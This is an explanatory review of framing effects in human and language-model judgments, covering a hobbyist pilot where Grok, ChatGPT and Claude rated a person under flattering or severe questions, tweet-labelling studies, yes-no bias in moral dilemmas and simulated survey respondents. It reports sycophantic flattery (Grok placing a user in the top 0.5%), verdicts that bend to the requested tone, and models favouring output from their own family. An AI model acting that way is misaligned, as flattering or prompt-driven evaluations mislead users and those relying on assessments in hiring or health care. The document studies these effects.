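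A newer analysis, *The Truth Effect Depends on Need for Cognition* by Zajdler, Rouder and Schnuerch, casts more doubt on the reversals. It sorts people into separate classes instead of placing everyone on one bell curve. In two datasets, it found one class with the usual truth effect and another with no effect, but no class that distrusted repeated statements. If many people are unaffected and others are strongly affected, a single bell curve may extend below zero even though nobody truly reverses. Two of the three researchers behind the 2020 analysis also worked on this one. The evidence that some people show no truth effect is currently better than the evidence that some show the opposite effect.

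### Objections to the test

von Bastian (2021), in *Are there Reliable Qualitative Individual Differences in Cognition?*, answers the question in the title with "Probably not". The argument isn't that reversals rarely appear in data, but that they probably come from underlying differences of degree. For example, Black people may recognise Black faces better than white faces, while white people do the opposite. The two groups differ in direction if the researcher compares Black faces with white ones, but both are better at recognising faces from their own group. For von Bastian, an apparent reversal is a reason to look for an explanation of this sort. Rouder and Haaf largely agree, and describe finding such explanations as a general goal of psychology.

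This objection matters more to psychologists than to people who build benchmarks. If flattery raises one rater's score and lowers another's, the average depends on who is on the panel, even if a single process explains both shifts. But knowing the process could help a researcher predict which raters' scores will rise and which will fall.

von Bastian also warns that differences in the size of an effect may reflect something else. If a slow person's response time rises from 1,000 to 1,500 milliseconds and a fast person's from 500 to 750, the first effect is twice as large in milliseconds, but both are increases of 50%. Ratings have a similar problem, because some people use the whole scale from 1 to 10 and others only the numbers from 5 to 8. A smaller shift from the second kind of rater doesn't necessarily mean less sensitivity to the question.

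Another criticism is that a person may not shift in the same direction each time. In *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed*, Hedge applied Rouder and Haaf's test to 40 people who did a number task in two sessions. The task measures a tendency to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. In each session, the test favoured the conclusion that some people have this tendency and others have the opposite one. But 12 of the 40 people had a positive estimated effect in one session and a negative one in the other.

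A researcher with only one session would have correctly concluded that the group was mixed, but might have misidentified who reversed. The average effect was small (15 milliseconds in the first session and 8 in the second), so many people were probably close to zero, where a little noise can change the sign. Hedge argues that researchers must measure whether individual effects are stable over time instead of assuming it, but doesn't reject the test. A benchmark team that wants to exclude raters who react badly to flattery would need to check that the same raters react badly on another day.

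### Different readings of the same number

People may respond differently to a frame because they understand it differently. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment with a version of the disease problem in which 600 people are at risk in a war-torn region. After choosing, 64% of participants said they had read the number in the certain option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most".

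These readings could produce shifts in opposite directions. "At least 200 saved" is better than "at least 400 die", but "at most 200 saved" is worse than "at most 400 die". In the results, only the "at least" readers showed the usual framing effect, and *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* adds that the "at most" readers showed a reversed one. This would be the kind of explanation von Bastian recommends, since all three groups could be trying to save as many lives as possible. 76% of participants chose the option that was better under their own reading.

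The evidence has weaknesses, however. Each participant saw only one frame, so the reversal is a difference between small groups and not a shift within any person. Participants also reported their interpretation after making their choice, so some may have picked the interpretation that best justified their choice.

If the framing effect arises only because people read the numbers differently, telling them the numbers are exact should remove it. In another of Mandel's experiments, 58% of people chose the certain option under one framing and 26% under the other. Adding "exactly" changed these figures to 59% and 43%, but the reduction in the gap was not statistically significant. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) repeated the comparison with about 98 people per group instead of Mandel's 38 and still found a strong framing effect. It also reports results from a colleague's classes, where 63%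 of students chose to save exactly 200 people for certain and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die for certain.

Different readings of a number may therefore explain some differences between people, but probably not most of the framing effect. The surrounding description also affects these readings. When Mandel stated both how many people would be saved and how many would not, the share who read the number as "exactly" rose from 30% to 59%, but the share who read it as "at most" also rose, from 6% to 17%. Raters may disagree about what a 7 out of 10 means, so a benchmark team should ask them how they understood the scale before attributing differences in their scores to flattery.

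### Do careful thinkers resist framing?

LeBoeuf and Shafir found almost no relation between how much students enjoy effortful thinking, as measured by the need for cognition scale, and how often their answers followed the frame. They gave 365 students one version each of up to seven framing problems and asked half the students to justify their answers. All seven problems produced a framing effect. On average, 63% of a student's answers matched the direction of the frame, compared with 50% if frames had no influence, and this share had a correlation of 0.02 with need for cognition.

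Having to justify an answer didn't generally reduce framing effects either. In one problem, where students chose between surgery and radiation for cancer, the effect was significant only among those who had to give reasons.

Need for cognition made a difference when students saw both frames. In the disease problem, 79% of those with high scores chose the same option twice, compared with 65% of those with low scores. But the frame had affected both groups' first answers equally, so the high scorers were apparently just better at noticing that they had seen the problem before. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that need for cognition didn't predict framing effects in the experiment by Levin and colleagues, where people had a week to forget their earlier answers.

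Later results are also mixed. Mandel and Kapler studied 190 students and 316 online workers and found that neither need for cognition nor several other measures of thinking style predicted whether people's choices matched the frame. But each person saw only one frame, so the measure can't show how much any individual shifted. Someone who always prefers the certain option would count as influenced if shown the positive frame but not if shown the negative one.

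Wyszynski and Diederich avoided this problem by giving everyone both frames, but their two experiments gave conflicting results. The first was in a laboratory, where 43 students each made 480 choices, including some to check attention, and the second was the online experiment. People who enjoyed taking risks showed a stronger framing effect in the laboratory but a weaker one online. Actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, made no clear difference in the laboratory but was associated with a stronger framing effect online, the opposite of what they had predicted. The two samples differed in many ways, and 1,065 of the 1,327 people who signed up for the online experiment dropped out or failed a check. A benchmark team therefore has little reason to think that choosing thoughtful raters would protect its scores from framing.

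Thinking harder may even strengthen some effects. In the newer analysis of the truth effect, Zajdler and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were more likely to belong to the class that trusted repeated statements more. They had predicted this, reasoning that people who think more deeply about a statement will find it easier to process the next time and may mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

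### Resisting an obviously leading question

A rater who recognises that a question is leading may try to correct for it. Suppose "His reasoning is remarkable, isn't it?" would raise two raters' scores by two points each if neither noticed the hint. If one corrects by one point and the other by three, their scores shift in opposite directions, by +1 and −1, only because they corrected by different amounts. Opposite shifts could also occur if one rater finds the question manipulative and marks the man down out of irritation.

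Some evidence suggests that people can partly correct for an influence they know about. Schnuerch and colleagues cite earlier work in which warning people about the truth effect reduced but didn't eliminate it. In experiments by Holmes and colleagues on sentences that compare girls with boys, some people noticed the influence and partly resisted it. Neither result establishes that people overcorrect, as a true reversal after flattery would require.

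None of these experiments with both frames used a flattering or leading question. They mostly tested choices between a certain option and a gamble, or ratings of repeated statements, so they are only indirect evidence about flattery. The six people in Corbinuw's pilot shifted in different directions, but one pair of answers per person isn't enough to distinguish a reversal from noise.

A better experiment would give each rater many transcripts, half with a neutral question and half with a flattering one, and swap the questions in a second session at least a week later. Raters would also answer some neutral questions twice, to measure noise, and at the end would say which answer they thought each question was meant to encourage. Repeating the experiment with new transcripts would show whether the flattering question lowered the same people's scores again. If the people whose scores fell both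 times were mostly those who had noticed the flattery, resistance would be a likely explanation. If different people's scores fell each time, noise or passing moods would be more likely.

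## A pilot with flattering and neutral questions

In the 2026 ObserverBench pilot, six people's scores moved in different directions after a flattering question. A machinist at an aviation plant, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Corbinuw, ran the pilot. The machinist had no research training and did the tests by hand on a phone.

The idea came from a long conversation that Corbinuw, a machinist, had with Grok during eight-hour milling jobs. When asked for an evaluation, Grok put Corbinuw's reasoning and erudition in the top 0.5%. Corbinuw was more offended than pleased and asked for an objective evaluation, and Grok then described an ordinary person. When asked for a critical evaluation, Grok was far harsher. But all three requests came in the same conversation, so Grok may have been reacting to Corbinuw's obvious dissatisfaction.

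The pilot avoided this by asking each question in a new conversation that contained only the full dialogue and that question. Corbinuw used two dialogues, one philosophical and one about the workplace, and asked Grok, ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate the same person using ten differently framed questions, for a total of 60 evaluations. Two people also answered the ten questions. Six others had already answered, on paper, an earlier set of five questions about the workplace dialogue.

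Corbinuw sorted the questions into groups and calculated eta squared from ten scores for each model and dialogue, and for each of the two people. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 for the models and was 0.33 and 0.56 for the two people. On their face, these values suggest that wording affects people's scores less than models' scores.

### Ten scores are very few

Corbinuw notes that an eta squared above 0.14 counts as a large effect in social psychology, and that every model result is at least five times that. In *why you should use omega squared*, Lakens (2015) traces this benchmark to Jacob Cohen, who in 1988 set the thresholds at 0.0099 for a small effect, 0.0588 for medium and 0.1379 for large. By this standard, both people also showed large effects.

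However, the benchmark applies to true effects, and an eta squared estimated from ten scores is usually much too high. If the wording made no difference, eta squared would still average 0.22 with three groups of questions, 0.33 with four and 0.44 with five. With four groups, noise alone would produce a value above 0.14 about 81% of the time.

Corbinuw's post doesn't give the number of groups, but there were probably at least three, since the questions were neutral, flattering or severe. The table gives the chance that noise alone would produce an eta squared at least as high as each result.

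| Rater and dialogue | Eta squared | Chance with three groups | Chance with four groups | Chance with five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, philosophical | 0.934 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, philosophical | 0.852 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude, philosophical | 0.808 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Grok, workplace | 0.918 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT, workplace | 0.712 | 1.3% | 4.6% | 12% |
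| Claude, workplace | 0.950 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| First person | 0.332 | 24% | 46% | 67% |
| Second person | 0.556 | 5.8% | 16% | 31% |

These percentages come from the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

F = (eta squared ÷ (groups − 1)) ÷ ((1 − eta squared) ÷ (scores − groups))

With four groups, the second person's F is (0.556 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.444 ÷ 6), or 2.5, which is below the usual significance threshold of 4.76. The first person's eta squared of 0.332 is almost exactly what noise would produce on average. The calculation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent between answers. It also assumes that Corbinuw fixed the groups before seeing the scores, because sorting the questions afterwards could make every eta squared too high.

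So noise is a poor explanation for most of the models' results but a plausible one for both people's. The wording may still have affected the two people. With four groups and ten scores, a result is significant only if eta squared reaches about 0.70, so the test would miss many real effects. Corbinuw also uses a threshold of 0.70 to separate the models from the people, and ChatGPT's score on the workplace dialogue only just passes it.

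The gap between people and models remains after correcting for chance. With four groups, epsilon squared is 0.00 and 0.33 for the two people and 0.57 to 0.93 for the models. All six model results are higher than both people's, which suggests a real difference, but they come from only three models. Even if people and models didn't differ, the two people would have the two lowest values among the five raters one time in ten.

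### Eta squared doesn't measure steadiness

Even with a precise estimate of eta squared, we couldn't tell which rater is steadier, because eta squared also depends on how much a rater's scores vary within each group of questions. Suppose a model scores a man's reasoning 6, 6 and 6 after three neutral questions and 8, 8 and 8 after three flattering ones, while a person scores it 4, 6 and 8 after the neutral questions and 6, 8 and 10 after the flattering ones. Both raters' averages shift by two points, but eta squared is 1 for the model and 0.27 for the person. The person's figure is lower because their scores vary more across similar questions, so a lower figure doesn't mean the person is steadier.

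Eta squared can also be high when the shift is trivial. It is 1 for a model that always gives 7.0 after a neutral question and 7.1 after a flattering one. Grok's drop from 9.5 to 4 on the philosophical dialogue was clearly not trivial, but the shifts in points show this better than eta squared does.

The pilot's high eta squared values are partly a result of its design. Each calculation covers one model and one dialogue, so little other than the question could make the scores vary. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* reports a much larger experiment, with six models and 600 combinations of prompt choices, on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. On gun control, question framing had the largest effect, with an eta squared of 0.160, followed by the choice of model at 0.065. The choice of model had the largest effect on the other two questions. The 0.160 is compatible with the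 pilot's 0.95 because the total variation in the larger experiment also includes differences between models and between other features of the prompts.

Corbinuw used a simpler measure of dispersion, OPSI, for the six people who answered five questions. Their average OPSI was 1.04, which Corbinuw describes as close to that of some of the models. This comparison does not suggest that people are steadier than the models, although the two question sets differed in length.

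The model and the people also answered under different conditions, which no choice of statistic can fix. A model in a clean session has no record of its earlier answers, but a person can't forget nine previous questions about the same dialogue. People who remember giving a 7 may repeat it, as many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students probably repeated their first choice. They may also notice that only the tone of the question is changing and guess what the test is about. A researcher would have to leave long gaps between questions or ask each person only one to approximate a clean session.

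### The six people who answered five questions

Corbinuw could not calculate eta squared because each person gave only five answers, and the groups of questions were small and uneven. Corbinuw instead compared individual answers, including the score that fell after flattery and the one that rose by five points, and concludes that each person had a stable direction, different from everyone else's.

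"Stable" is too strong, because nobody answered the same question twice. Suppose flattery raises each person's score by one point on average, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of one point. Then at least one of six people would probably give a lower score after flattery. The single reversal is therefore weak evidence that flattery lowers anyone's score.

The five-point rise is harder to attribute to noise, because under the same assumptions the chance that any of the six would rise that much is below 5%. This suggests that some people respond to flattery much more strongly than others, unless the noise was larger than assumed or the person misread the scale. The pilot therefore gives somewhat better evidence that flattery affects people to different degrees than that it affects them in different directions, but the evidence for each comes from one person.

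Corbinuw contrasts people, who disagree with each other about which way to lean, with models, which follow the prompt. This may be right, but the pilot's results for people and models aren't directly comparable. Three models are too few to show how much models vary, and eta squared doesn't measure direction, so a high value doesn't establish that all three moved the same way.

### Questions that ask for praise or severity

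Some of the ten questions told the rater which standard to apply, such as grading like a teacher or being maximally critical. On these questions, a model that follows the instructions will have a higher eta squared than one that ignores them. The two people may have had lower values partly because they gave their honest opinion whatever the question asked for. The pilot can't distinguish resistance to framing from being less able or less willing to follow instructions.

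Instructions of this kind can also have large effects in ordinary grading. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* cites earlier work in which small changes to the model's assigned role or the wording of the marking criteria could move an essay by a full grade band.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) gives models personality questionnaires under different instructions and calculates an effect size for the change in their answers. A repeat of the pilot could measure the effect of requests for lenient and severe marking in the same way. It could then vary the tone while keeping the requested standard fixed. If scores still moved by several points, compliance with the requested standard would no longer be a good explanation.

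The pilot is decent evidence that these models' verdicts on a person depend heavily on the kind of evaluation someone requests. Corbinuw worries about this dependence in AI agents used in hiring, health care, law and government, where the official who writes the request may not realise how much it affects the answer.

### Is it sycophancy?

Corbinuw argues that the swings are not sycophancy, which earlier research describes as models giving up a stated position when a user pushes back. In a clean session, the model has no earlier position to give up and the user doesn't push back. Corbinuw proposes instead that the models have no stable opinion of the person, or none they can reliably use, and produce a new one to suit each question.

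This argument depends on a narrow definition of sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image they want to have of themselves. This includes flattery that supports an unstated belief, so a model can be sycophantic in its first reply. In UK AISI's experiments, small changes in how a user phrased a single message also affected sycophancy.

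A wider definition covers the flattering verdicts more easily than the harsh ones, because calling someone superficial doesn't protect their self-image. Obedience explains both kinds of verdict. Obedience doesn't explain why Grok denied any interest in technical details when the dialogue contained a technical exchange, but a model trying hard to be critical could make that mistake and still have a stable opinion.

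### Judging from a written summary

Corbinuw tested whether the models lack a stable opinion by asking each one to write down its conclusion about the person in the workplace dialogue, then answer the same ten questions using only that summary. If a missing opinion was the problem, writing one down should have made the scores depend less on the question.

Eta squared fell from 0.950 to 0.632 for Claude and from 0.918 to 0.803 for Grok, but rose from 0.712 to 0.845 for ChatGPT. Corbinuw reports that Grok contradicted its own summary on the same screen. Each figure is based on only ten scores, so the changes for Grok and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. Claude's drop is larger, but it could mean that the questions moved its scores less or that its scores varied more within each group.

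A summary also leaves out information. In Levin and Gaeth's account of the beef experiment, a label matters more when people know less about the meat. A model that reads a paragraph instead of the whole dialogue might likewise rely more on the question, which would fit ChatGPT's result. An obedient model can also grade a summary harshly or generously, just as it can a dialogue. A model with a stable opinion could therefore still produce high figures in this test, so the test can't settle whether the models had one.

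### What repeating the questions would add

Corbinuw published a script that runs the full test on another model in about 20 calls, one for each combination of dialogue and question. Running the test ten times would take about 200 calls and directly measure how much the model's grades vary when the same call is repeated. Corbinuw also wanted to vary the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, but couldn't. Tamba (2026) argues in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that fixing the temperature is not enough to make a model's grades reproducible.

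The service that runs the model can also add noise. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned two studies with LLM judges and fixed every threshold in advance, but neither study got past the check of the judge's reliability, even though the requests went through correctly. Running the model on a private server, with software designed to keep other requests from affecting the result, helped only when the server was lightly loaded. Under heavy load, disagreement between repeated readings rose 8.4-fold, back to about the level of a shared service.

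Noise of this kind would normally lower the models' eta squared, because it makes answers to similar questions differ. But it could raise eta squared if each group of questions ran on a different day, since a change in the service would then look like an effect of wording. Repeats should therefore mix questions from different groups and spread them over several days.

Another weakness is that Claude, one of the three models studied, extracted some of the scores from the written answers. UK AISI mentions studies in which models gave higher grades to output from their own model family. Such a bias could hardly affect copying "9.5 out of 10", but it could more easily affect turning a verbal verdict into a number. Claude's own figures are the highest and second lowest of the six, so they show no consistent pattern. Corbinuw disclosed the problem and published the raw answers, so others can extract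 the scores again.

Repeating the test with people is harder, and the pilot's numbers are a poor guide to how many to recruit. Lakens gives an example with four groups and a true eta squared of 0.0588. A small study would report about 0.094 on average, and a researcher who trusted that figure would recruit 112 people instead of the 180 needed. The new study would then have a 57% chance of detecting the effect, not the intended 80%. With two people and ten scores each, the pilot's error could be far larger. Whether people are as sensitive to wording as models is a question for larger comparisons, such as the one by Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*

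## Are people steadier than models when the wording changes?

The ObserverBench pilot, with two people and three models, was too small to show whether people's judgments are steadier than models'. Larger studies have tested both with similar changes, but few changed only the wording. Most also compare the average of a large group of people with individual models, which favours people because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

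### The same tweets in different layouts

The closest comparison is the tweet-labelling experiment by Reiter and colleagues. Its human ratings come from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). Kern and colleagues recruited 917 Americans online in late 2022 and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. All five versions gave the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech, and differed only in the layout and order of the questions.

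| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen, with options to select | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

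The standard deviation across the five versions is 3.31 percentage points for offensive language and 2.70 for hate speech.

Reiter and colleagues gave the same tweets to models dating from 2024 to 2026: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Medium 3.5. In six of the task designs, the models only had to label the tweets. The designs differed in whether a model answered both questions in one request, which question came first, and whether it received tweets one at a time or six at a time. Across these six designs, the standard deviation was 463 basis points for offensive language and 513 for hate speech, which is 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures.

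The paper's abstract gives a wider gap, 560–572 basis points for models against 270–331 for people, but the models faced an extra kind of change. Their range covers all twelve designs, half of which also asked for a confidence score with each label. No human version did this. On average, asking for the score raised the share of tweets that models labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share they labelled hate speech by 1.0 percentage point.

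Another of the paper's comparisons is even less equal. It divides the total variance in the estimated share by the variance expected just from sampling 3,000 tweets. The result is 13–15 for people, 76.7 for models on offensive language and 110.6 for models on hate speech. But the models' figures include the effect of switching models, while the human figures include no similar change, such as switching from American to Indian annotators.

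### Which models were unsteady?

The matched figures combine seven very different models. Reiter and colleagues also report how much each design choice moved each model's labels, which is enough to estimate a spread for each model. For GPT-5.4, answering both questions together raised the share of offensive tweets by 0.2 points if offensive language came first and lowered it by 2.2 points if hate speech came first. Grouping the tweets lowered it by 0.1 points. Adding these effects together gives six estimated shares, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The following table shows the results of the same calculation for the other models.

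| Rater | Spread for offensive language (points) | Spread for hate speech (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Groups of about 180 people | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The model figures are approximate because they assume that each design choice has the same effect regardless of the other choices. Combined across models, they come to 5.0 and 4.7 points, close to the reported 4.6 and 5.1.

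GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 were steadier than the human groups on both questions. For offensive language, most of the models' extra spread relative to humans comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that often gave different answers even when nothing changed. The other six models have a combined spread of about 2.9 points, slightly below the human 3.3. For hate speech, the same six have a combined spread of about 4.1 points, well above the human 2.7, and much of this comes from Mistral Large 3.

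People judged tweets one at a time, so grouping the tweets had no close human counterpart. Excluding grouping, the seven models' combined spread is about 2.1 points for offensive language and 3.8 for hate speech. On the changes that both people and models faced in some form, models were therefore steadier than people on one question and less steady on the other.

Because different people answered each version, some of the human spread must come from chance differences between the groups. Suppose annotators differ in how readily they call a tweet offensive, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of 180 annotators would then vary by 15 ÷ √180, or 1.1 points, even if the task stayed the same. Removing this variation would lower the human spread only from 3.3 to 3.1 points for offensive language and from 2.7 to 2.5 for hate speech.

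Using different people for each version is a much bigger problem for conclusions about individuals. Each person labelled tweets under only one version, so the data can't show how framing changed any one person's labels, and opposite shifts could have cancelled out across the group.

A model's individual labels can also change while the total stays steady. The share of tweets that Mistral Medium 3.5 labeled offensive hardly moved between designs, but its usual label changed for 19.8% of the tweets. A researcher estimating how common offensive tweets are could ignore most of these changes, but they could affect a moderator's decision about whether to remove a particular tweet.

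Kern and colleagues compared the human majority labels from each pair of versions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures are lower than the median kappa of 0.76 for a model under two designs, but the model was the same rater both times, while different people labeled each version. With only three people per tweet, two groups would disagree even under the same version. Having a second group label the tweets under the same version would show how much of the disagreement comes from changing the people.

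### Opposite reactions to a joint question

People and models reacted in opposite directions when they had to judge offensive language and hate speech together. The share of tweets labeled offensive fell by 5.98 percentage points among people, but rose by 2.67 points among models when the question about offensive language came first. Reiter and colleagues conclude that testing a task on people can reveal its risks but can't predict how a particular model will react.

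That advice is sound, but the result is weak evidence of a general difference between people and models. The joint task differed slightly between the two. People selected whichever labels applied, so a tired annotator could easily leave one out, whereas the models had to write a label for each question. The results also varied between models. The share rose by 6.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 6.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, but by no more than 0.3 for GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B.

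People also don't always react to a joint question in the same way. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which annotators called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen. When the questions were on separate screens, they called 35.4% or 33.8% offensive, depending on the order. Their answers shifted in the same direction as the models' later did.

### Reversed moral questions

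Reversing a question comes closer to changing only the wording. Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" offer the same choice, so a consistent person who answers yes to one should answer no to the other.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to such questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2023 and 2024. The study had to separate omission bias from yes–no bias. A rater with omission bias prefers doing nothing, and would answer no to the question about leaving the call and yes to the one about staying. Those answers are consistent, though the preference behind them may be a bad moral principle. A rater with a yes–no bias might answer no to both,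 which is contradictory because the rater would be neither staying nor leaving.

Cheung and colleagues found that the models had a stronger omission bias than people, and that most of them also leaned towards no. Both patterns appeared in an experiment with 474 people and again in one with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in the Reddit dilemmas, the average gap between yes and no was 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

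This is the clearest result in favour of people, though some of the paired questions may not be exact opposites. 404 Media describes the pairs as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?" Someone could consistently answer no to both if either choice would be acceptable. Such pairs could make both people and models look less consistent than they are, but they don't explain why the gap was larger for models.

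The gap may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without this training didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. If this training is the cause, developers may be able to reduce the gap.

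### Did the judgment change, or only the answer?

A model that answers no to both questions may have no settled opinion about the call, or it may have one but be biased toward the word "no" or whichever option comes last. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", a change that shouldn't affect a rater with a firm view.

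Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these possibilities. The experiment covers ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them with several levels of reasoning, and 20 moral dilemmas. It asks whether the model approves of an action and, separately, whether it opposes it. It also prints "yes" first in some questions and "no" first in others. For each order, Huang calculates:

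gap = chance of choosing the action when that requires "yes" − chance of choosing it when that requires "no"

A model that always follows its opinion has a gap of 0, and one that always writes "no" has a gap of −1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the gap was −0.91 with "yes" printed first. The reported components imply a gap of about −0.49 with "no" printed first. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the bias toward the word "no". Half the difference between them, −0.21, measures the bias toward the option printed last. These two biases therefore account for most of what looked like inconsistent moral judgment.

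Other models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a gap of only −0.08, so it would have appeared consistent in a test with reversed questions. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the question, the meaning of each label and the printed order. The model still preferred the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it. This preference measured 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. The original test had hidden it because both questions had an affirmative answer.

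The size of a gap also depends on how undecided a rater is. Huang models the chance of choosing an action as:

chance = logistic((opinion ± pull) ÷ width)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The opinion runs from −1 to 1, the pull is the effect of the wording, and the width reflects how gradually the rater's answers change with the opinion. Suppose the pull is 0.1 and the width is 0.2. A rater with an opinion of 0 chooses the action 62% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other, a gap of 24 points. For a rater with an opinion of 0.8, the same pull gives 99% and 97%, a gap of 2 points.

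This could also explain the small human gap in the Reddit dilemmas. Even if people were evenly split, most of them could have had firm opinions that the wording was unlikely to change. A model whose own answers were evenly split would have been much easier to sway. The people would still have been steadier on those dilemmas, but perhaps not on ones they found harder. Huang didn't test people, so the human gap of 4.6 points still has several possible causes.

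The same experiment suggests that free-text answers can avoid the problem. Huang had LLM judges from two model families record the decision in each reply. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite decisions. The decisions also correlated well with numerical ratings of the same actions (median 0.87 across model configurations). A model that gives unsteady yes-or-no answers may therefore still have a stable judgment.

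### Reviews with an added clause

Lior and colleagues added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each product review, which changed the information as well as the wording. Their comparison therefore tests whether models react to a mixed review as people do, not whether either is consistent. The eleven models included GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. The correlation with the share of people who reversed their judgment of a review was at least 0.52 for every model and lowest for GPT-3.5. Both people and models usually reversed their judgment more often when a positive clause followed a complaint than when a complaint followed praise.

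GPT-5-mini was sometimes more easily swayed than people and sometimes less. All five people labeled "I love it! But it's too expensive" positive overall, whereas the model labeled it negative. When a sentence about childhood trauma ended by mentioning resilience and growth, people tended to label it positive, but the model still labeled it negative.

Lior and colleagues also report a variance of 0.137 among human annotators and 0.108 among models. They calculated it mainly to check that the online workers weren't copying answers from a chatbot, since people usually disagree more than models do. The models' lower variance means that they agreed more with one another, not that each was harder to sway, because eleven models that all made the same mistake after an added clause would have a variance of zero.

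In a better test of wording from the same paper, the team paraphrased the reviews without changing the facts. Models kept their positive or negative label in just over 70% of cases. The team didn't ask people to rate the paraphrases, so the study can't show whether people would have kept their labels more often.

### Simulated people overreact

Some researchers use models to simulate survey respondents, giving each simulated respondent a real person's traits, such as age, education and politics. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested whether these simulated respondents react to news stories as real people do. The human results came from an earlier experiment that asked people for their views on federal spending, some after reading a news story about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. Bang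 and colleagues simulated 400 respondents for each group.

The stories moved people's views on the related topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Simulated respondents' views moved by 0.64 with Qwen3.8-27B and 0.45 with Gemma 4. On a scale where views have a standard deviation of 2 points, the shifts would be 0.2 points for people, 1.3 for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. Qwen's simulated effects followed a similar pattern to the human effects, with a correlation of 0.85, but were more than five times as large.

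Simulated respondents probably react more to wording because they have little else to go on. A real person who reads a story about crime already has opinions about police spending, while a simulated person has only a few lines of description. Bang and colleagues gave some simulated respondents more lasting traits, including personal values and opinions that differed from their party's. These respondents' answers shifted by 0.39 to 0.48 standard deviations with Qwen and 0.31 with Gemma. This fits the explanation, but they were still at least three times as reactive as people.

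The study also shows that giving consistent answers over time says little about how sensitive a respondent is to framing. In a separate survey, people changed sides on 8.1% of questions when they answered them again ten days later. Nearly every kind of simulated respondent based on Gemma changed sides less often, yet the standard ones reacted 4.5 times as strongly as people to the news stories.

In these experiments, the models were playing the part of someone else, and the stories gave readers new things to think about. The results are a good reason not to test a questionnaire on simulated people alone, but they don't show that Qwen or Gemma would overreact to a leading question when judging an essay without playing a role.

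### Models that recognise the experiment

A famous experiment is a poor test of a model whose training data describes it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The framing effect was 2 percentage points when the prompt presented the problem as a routine task and 62 points when it named the psychological experiment. In the second case, the model chose the certain option 99.4% of the time when the outcomes were described as gains and 37.5% of the time when they were described as losses.

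Naming the experiment had a larger effect on an invented problem without a disease (79 points, compared with 62), so memory of the original percentages doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The model may have learned what people are supposed to do in a framing experiment and applied this to the new problem. But there was only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between the two effects could come from the particular stories.

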